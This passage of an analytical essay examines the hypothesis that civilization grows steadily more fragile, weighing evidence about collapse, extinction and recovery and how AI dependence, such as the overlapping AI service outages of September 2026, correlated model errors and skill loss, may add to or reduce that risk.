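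Hidden flaws make it harder to return to earlier systems. Engineers could go back one step if they discovered each dangerous dependency as soon as they created it, but a flaw may stay hidden until every version without it is obsolete. Civilization could then be "4 or 5 steps past" the point of safe return, with no chance of restoring the earlier systems before they were needed.

Manheim's examples show that returning to older technology would take too long to prevent a collapse, not that it would be impossible. Breeding and training enough draft horses to replace tractors would take many years, while a city without food deliveries has days or weeks. Millions could die in the meantime even if survivors eventually bred enough horses, but a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent.

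### Whether collapse approaches certainty

Even a small constant yearly risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain over a long enough time. This is also true if the risk comes from asteroids, so it does not depend on technology or fragility. The hypothesis adds something only if it includes a claim about how the risk changes.

A falling risk of collapse refutes the hypothesis only if it falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk in each century is 10% divided by the number of the century, so that it is 10% in the first, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on. Collapse is still certain eventually, although the chance that it has happened takes about 50,000 years to pass one half. If the risk is instead 10% divided by the square of the century's number, it falls to 2.5% in the second century and 1.1% in the third, and the chance that collapse ever happens is only 16%. In general, when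 the risk in each period is independent and below 100%, collapse is certain if the risks add up to infinity and avoidable if their sum is finite.

Manheim's assumptions would keep the risk from falling towards zero only if they held indefinitely, but he gives reasons to think only that they hold now. If engineers someday learned to find hidden dependencies, or governments paid for backups, the risk could begin a lasting decline. Even if firms always invested too little, fragility might level off, because they would still protect themselves against their own losses. Collapse would then still be certain eventually, but only because that is true of any constant risk.

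The hypothesis also has no deadline, so no finite period without a collapse could refute it. A claim about the next hundred years would be easier to test and more useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on resilience, but Manheim doesn't estimate the risk for any period.

### From collapse to existential catastrophe

In the 2018 draft, Manheim concedes that even a near-complete collapse of food supplies would probably leave some self-sufficient group alive, with enough genetic diversity to continue. He then argues that conflict could destroy this group, because food would run out gradually and starving people would have little reason not to take huge risks to capture supplies. Small groups would also find it harder to hide in a closely connected world. The 2020 version omits this passage and has no other argument about what would happen to the survivors, although its abstract still refers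 to existential risk.

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* gives reasons to doubt the argument from conflict. Rodriguez expects violent competition if food, water and power systems fail worldwide, because the remaining goods would support billions of people for only several months to a year. But the fighting should mostly subside once there are enough supplies for those still alive, since attacking others would then be more dangerous than leaving them alone. In the mildest of three cases, where half the world's population has died but infrastructure and climate are intact, Rodriguez expects at least ten million people to survive the violence. The collapse Manheim describes might begin before anyone has died, in which case more people would compete for the same stocks and use them up sooner.

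Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who depend least on the systems Manheim worries about. Humanity would go extinct only if it fell below a viable population, which Rodriguez puts at 100 to 1,000 people. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is about 1 in 3,000.

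This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A 1% chance of something that would kill every group would make extinction about thirty times as likely. The conflict over supplies that Manheim describes could do this, but raiders would need fuel, vehicles and communications to hunt down groups on every continent, and the collapse would be destroying all of these. The danger would be greatest early on, while armies still functioned. Rodriguez spent only an hour or two on the question of conflict, and is unsure whether the fighting would use up supplies before enough people had learned to farm.

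Humanity could survive a collapse without recovering from it. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez put the chance of regaining technological civilization at 97% to 99.99%. The calculation compares the time rebuilding might take, from 100 to 33,000 years, with the yearly chance that a natural disaster wipes out humanity, about 1 in 870,000. It therefore assumes that survivors would rebuild industry if they lived long enough, which is the point in doubt. When publishing the draft more than two years later, Rodriguez warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. Rodriguez also considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for millennia.

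In Existential Crunch, Jehn is less confident that survivors would rebuild industry. He estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take around 5,000 years under favourable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He expects survivors to rebuild at least complex pre-industrial states, provided that the collapse has not ruined the environment, because several regions developed such states independently. But industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about why. Survivors would also have less coal that is easy to reach, although they could melt down already refined metal. A Happier World's video summary of a chapter of the philosopher Will MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives the loss of accessible coal as an extra reason to stop burning it now.

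Haydn Belfield reaches a similar view in his chapter in Centeno's *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). He considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. If those systems were also permanent, a civilization could regain all its technology and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

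A recent simulation of collapse and recovery tests neither Manheim's claim about growing fragility nor whether a real civilization would recover. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled ten possible futures over a thousand years, with 200 runs of each. In the model, a civilization collapses when it exhausts its resources or a random hazard strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and then starts again with part of its original resources. The rules therefore guarantee recovery, and the risk of a random hazard stays fixed as technology advances. Seven of the futures collapsed in every run and two never did, but those two were assumed to have no resource depletion and no hazards. Blanco and colleagues state that they did not derive their values for collapse and recovery from observation.

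If Manheim is right about the trend, a civilization that recovered from collapse would still be in danger, because it would face the same incentives to choose efficiency over resilience. The EA Forum page on the hypothesis raises the possibility of a series of collapses, each harder to recover from than the last. Even if the chance of recovery stayed at 97%, the chance of recovering from ten collapses in a row would be only 74%. Humanity could therefore eventually fail to recover, even if it was likely to recover from any single collapse.

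## What AI adds to the risk and what it could remove

Manheim published his article two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it mentions AI only in passing. One of his examples is a corn farm that relies on machine-learning programs, which run on remote servers and use satellite images to help decide where to water. He also argues that people often make up for the weaknesses of their machines by sharing information or spreading decisions among themselves, so a system's robustness depends on both the people and the machines. He thinks automation reduces this protection, and cites Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on military competition for technological superiority, which argues that competition inevitably pushes humans out of the loop. In his conclusion, Manheim adds that companies and states may gain from technological races that favour growth over robustness, but he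 doesn't say that these are races to build AI.

The rest of the case about AI comes from later authors or is an inference from Manheim's argument. The main inference is that AI could contribute to a collapse while doing what its owners want. If a program schedules irrigation well for ten years, the farm has little reason to keep paying someone who can do it by hand. The farm is then in trouble if the program stops, and so is a whole region if the program makes the same mistake everywhere. Much research on AI risk concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, but solving that problem would not protect the farms from a power cut at a data centre.

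### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services failed within an hour and a half of one another. Outages at a single provider are common, but as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted, it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The companies' status pages and statements give the following picture, in Pacific Time:

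| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | First fix at 8:17; resolved at 9:55 | A routing error, for the first period of trouble |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) is the source for the causes of the outages, and it also reports a second period of errors at OpenAI after the first fix. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* says OpenAI's incident ended at 9:55, while ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says 9:15. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service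 Outages* says Google had not acknowledged any incident.

Nobody had confirmed a common cause by the next day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. One possible link between Claude and Grok is Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. Anthropic had signed a deal to rent all of its capacity, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and it did not name an outside provider when it explained the failure. Claude's recorded trouble began seven minutes before Grok's, which doesn't rule out a shared cause because two companies may detect the same failure at different times.

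A rough calculation shows how much a link between two of the services would matter. Suppose each of the three has one three-hour outage a month, at random. If the outages are independent, all three will be down together about once in 1,600 years. If Claude and Grok always fail together, all three will be down together about once a decade. These outage rates are invented, and the results are very sensitive to them. With weekly outages, three independent services would all be down together about once in 20 years. Real outages may also cluster at busy times of day, which would make coincidences more likely.

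Some users also speculated that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, though OpenAI blamed a routing error. Backups can still fail in this way. If three providers each serve a third of all users and one fails, the other two must each handle 50% more traffic. If two fail, the last must handle three times its usual load. A provider has little commercial reason to keep that much capacity idle for its rivals' customers.

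Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. For at least 34 minutes that morning, a firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as a backup could not count on either. The firm could not have known in advance how independent the two were. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't assess their systemic risk when several providers fail together without a clear cause. He recommended using several models, along with having fallback workflows and looking at the infrastructure behind each provider.

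A second provider still helps when only the first is down, and the outages are not evidence that rival providers usually fail together. They are also weak evidence about collapse, because all the services returned within hours and most users could wait or do the work themselves. An outage of the same length would be far more serious if hospitals or power grids could no longer run without these services. A model running on a firm's own computers would have been unaffected unless it depended on the same services in some other way.

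An earlier failure is firmer evidence that an AI company's services can depend on outside suppliers. According to OpenAI (2026), network maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers went wrong on 23 July 2026 and disrupted traffic in one region. Services first recovered after about three and a half hours. The provider's automated defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then caused a second wave of disruption that delayed full recovery until almost seven hours after the failure began.

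### Errors that different models share

Users notice an outage at once but may not notice a wrong answer, particularly if they check it with a second model that makes the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with similar designs tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the 60% may not apply to current models, and test questions may not resemble the decisions that matter most.

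Suppose two models each make an error in 2% of tasks, and a firm accepts an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of tasks. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of those, the firm accepts a wrong answer about once in 7,500 tasks. But if one model is wrong in half of the cases where the other is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, the firm accepts a wrong answer about once in 170 tasks. The second model then catches 70% of the first model's errors, compared with over 99% if their errors are independent. A list of suppliers would not reveal this common-cause failure, because the models have separate owners and brand names.

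### Losing the ability to manage without AI

The harm from an outage or a shared error depends partly on whether people can still do the work themselves. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) offers a theoretical economic model of how that ability might decline. The paper derives its results from assumptions and illustrates them with simulations.

Each person in the model has two quantities that change over time. Cognitive capital, *k*, is the ability to reason and check work without AI. Cognitive debt, *b*, is the stock of work a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. People choose *a*, the share of demanding work they hand to AI, and *x*, the effort they put into practising without it. In the next period, the two quantities are

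*k*′ = (1 − *δ*)*k* + *ℓ*(1 − *a*) + *νx*

*b*′ = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − *ρx*

In the first equation, skill fades at rate *δ* and grows with unaided work and practice. In the second, debt compounds at rate *r*, grows faster the more a person hands over, and shrinks with practice. Using AI as a tutor or to check one's own reasoning does not count towards *a*, so the model does not treat all AI use as harmful.

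In normal times, handing more work to AI raises output and the debt does no visible harm. Under stress, such as an outage or a problem beyond the AI's abilities, the AI is less useful and people also lose output in proportion to their debt.

Calm periods raise the risk of a crisis because people judge that risk by how often they have seen one. After each period without a crisis, they lower their estimate by a fixed proportion. With an invented proportion of 10%, an initial estimate of 30% falls to about 10% after ten calm periods. As people worry less, they hand over more work, so debt rises relative to capital and a crisis becomes more likely. Eventually they underestimate the risk. Meng compares this to the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises, in which long stability encourages borrowers to take on too much debt.

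In the model, failures are shared for two reasons. People who use the same AI systems make correlated errors, so a crisis becomes more likely as a few systems gain more of the market. Widespread use also lowers the quality of AI for everyone, because models increasingly train on AI-generated text and fewer people can catch their mistakes.

People who must keep up their output to stay employed may respond to an AI failure by using more AI instead of rebuilding their lost skills. Meng finds that this happens when the value of current output exceeds the future value of recovering those skills. People also use more AI than is good for society as a whole, because each person bears only part of the harm from a shared crisis. This is Manheim's argument about underinvestment in resilience, applied to skills instead of equipment.

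The model adds a mechanism that Manheim's argument lacked, by which fragility grows during quiet periods even if the technology doesn't become more complex. But much of the result depends on the model's assumptions. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than skills fade, and acknowledges that otherwise the ratio of debt to capital might correct itself. The result also requires people to misunderstand the risk, because someone who knew how debt affects the probability of a crisis would not necessarily relax during calm periods. And the growth in reliance has to outweigh the effect of declining AI quality, which would discourage use.

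That decline is doubtful because the model caps AI quality at a fixed level, whereas real systems have improved quickly as their use has spread. Better AI might not remove the danger, because people in the model respond to it by handing over more work. The model also assumes that a person with no skill gets no output from AI. As AI agents need less supervision, this assumption becomes less realistic and the loss of skill becomes harder to see in normal times.

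The direct evidence is limited. Meng cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants who used AI did worse than a control group on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that people can rely on AI too much, but not that their skills decline over the years. A loss of skill is also far less severe than a collapse of civilization, which the model does not attempt to represent.

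### Other accounts of gradual AI risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) is closer to Manheim's subject. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The final stage resembles that of the fragile world hypothesis, but people have a chance to notice Kasirzadeh's harms because they do damage as they accumulate, while the dependencies that worry Manheim are useful until they fail.

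Kasirzadeh also wrote *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) with Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards. The paper distinguishes four levels of systemic risk from AI and includes failures that arise when many AI agents interact. It criticises the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The September outages support this criticism, because none of the companies gave a dangerous capability as a cause. A law based only on what models can do would not cover the risk created when two providers rent the same data centre.

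### Finding weaknesses and rewriting old systems

AI may also weaken two of the supports for Manheim's argument, hidden fragility and path dependence. He anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he suggests that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, might guarantee limits on how systems depend on one another.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof therefore protects against shared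 errors much better than a second model's opinion would.

The guarantees are narrow, though. One is that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run a single sequence of instructions and the input is below a set size. Such a proof rules out one class of hidden flaw in a component, but it doesn't show what else will stop if the component becomes unavailable, which is the guarantee Manheim hoped for.

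AI has also made replacing old code much less work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days. Manheim's examples of path dependence included old programs that nobody can run on new machines. If a rewrite takes days, an organisation can move such a program to new hardware instead of depending on an emulator. It could also maintain two versions of a critical program, a kind of variety engineers usually remove to save effort. But if the same model writes both versions, they may well contain the same flaws.

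Physical infrastructure would benefit less. An AI system might have found that several paint suppliers bought pigment from the same factory, but only if it had access to their purchasing records. Someone would still have had to build a second factory. Engineers could use AI to rewrite a farm's irrigation software so that it runs on a computer in the barn instead of a remote server, but the pumps would still need electricity and spare parts.

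If AI makes safeguards cheaper, firms will buy some that they now refuse. But it would also become cheaper to connect systems and add features, so total fragility could rise or fall. AI could also produce enough wealth to undermine Manheim's assumption that there will be no large surplus to spend on robustness.

Some of these gains would survive the loss of the AI that produced them. Finished code keeps running, and a proof remains valid as long as the code and the assumptions behind it stay the same. It is less certain that people could maintain the code without AI. Sumner's project converted almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could read closely. If nobody learns the new code afterwards, fixing the next serious bug may require another AI. Protection that depends on AI running continuously, such as a program that balances a power grid minute by minute, would end as soon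 as the AI stopped.

Organisations could test whether people can still do the work without AI before an emergency. Meng proposes professional exams taken without AI and stress tests for work that depends on it. A farm could switch off its irrigation program for a few days in a wet month, when a mistake would do little harm, and find out whether anyone still knows how to open the valves.
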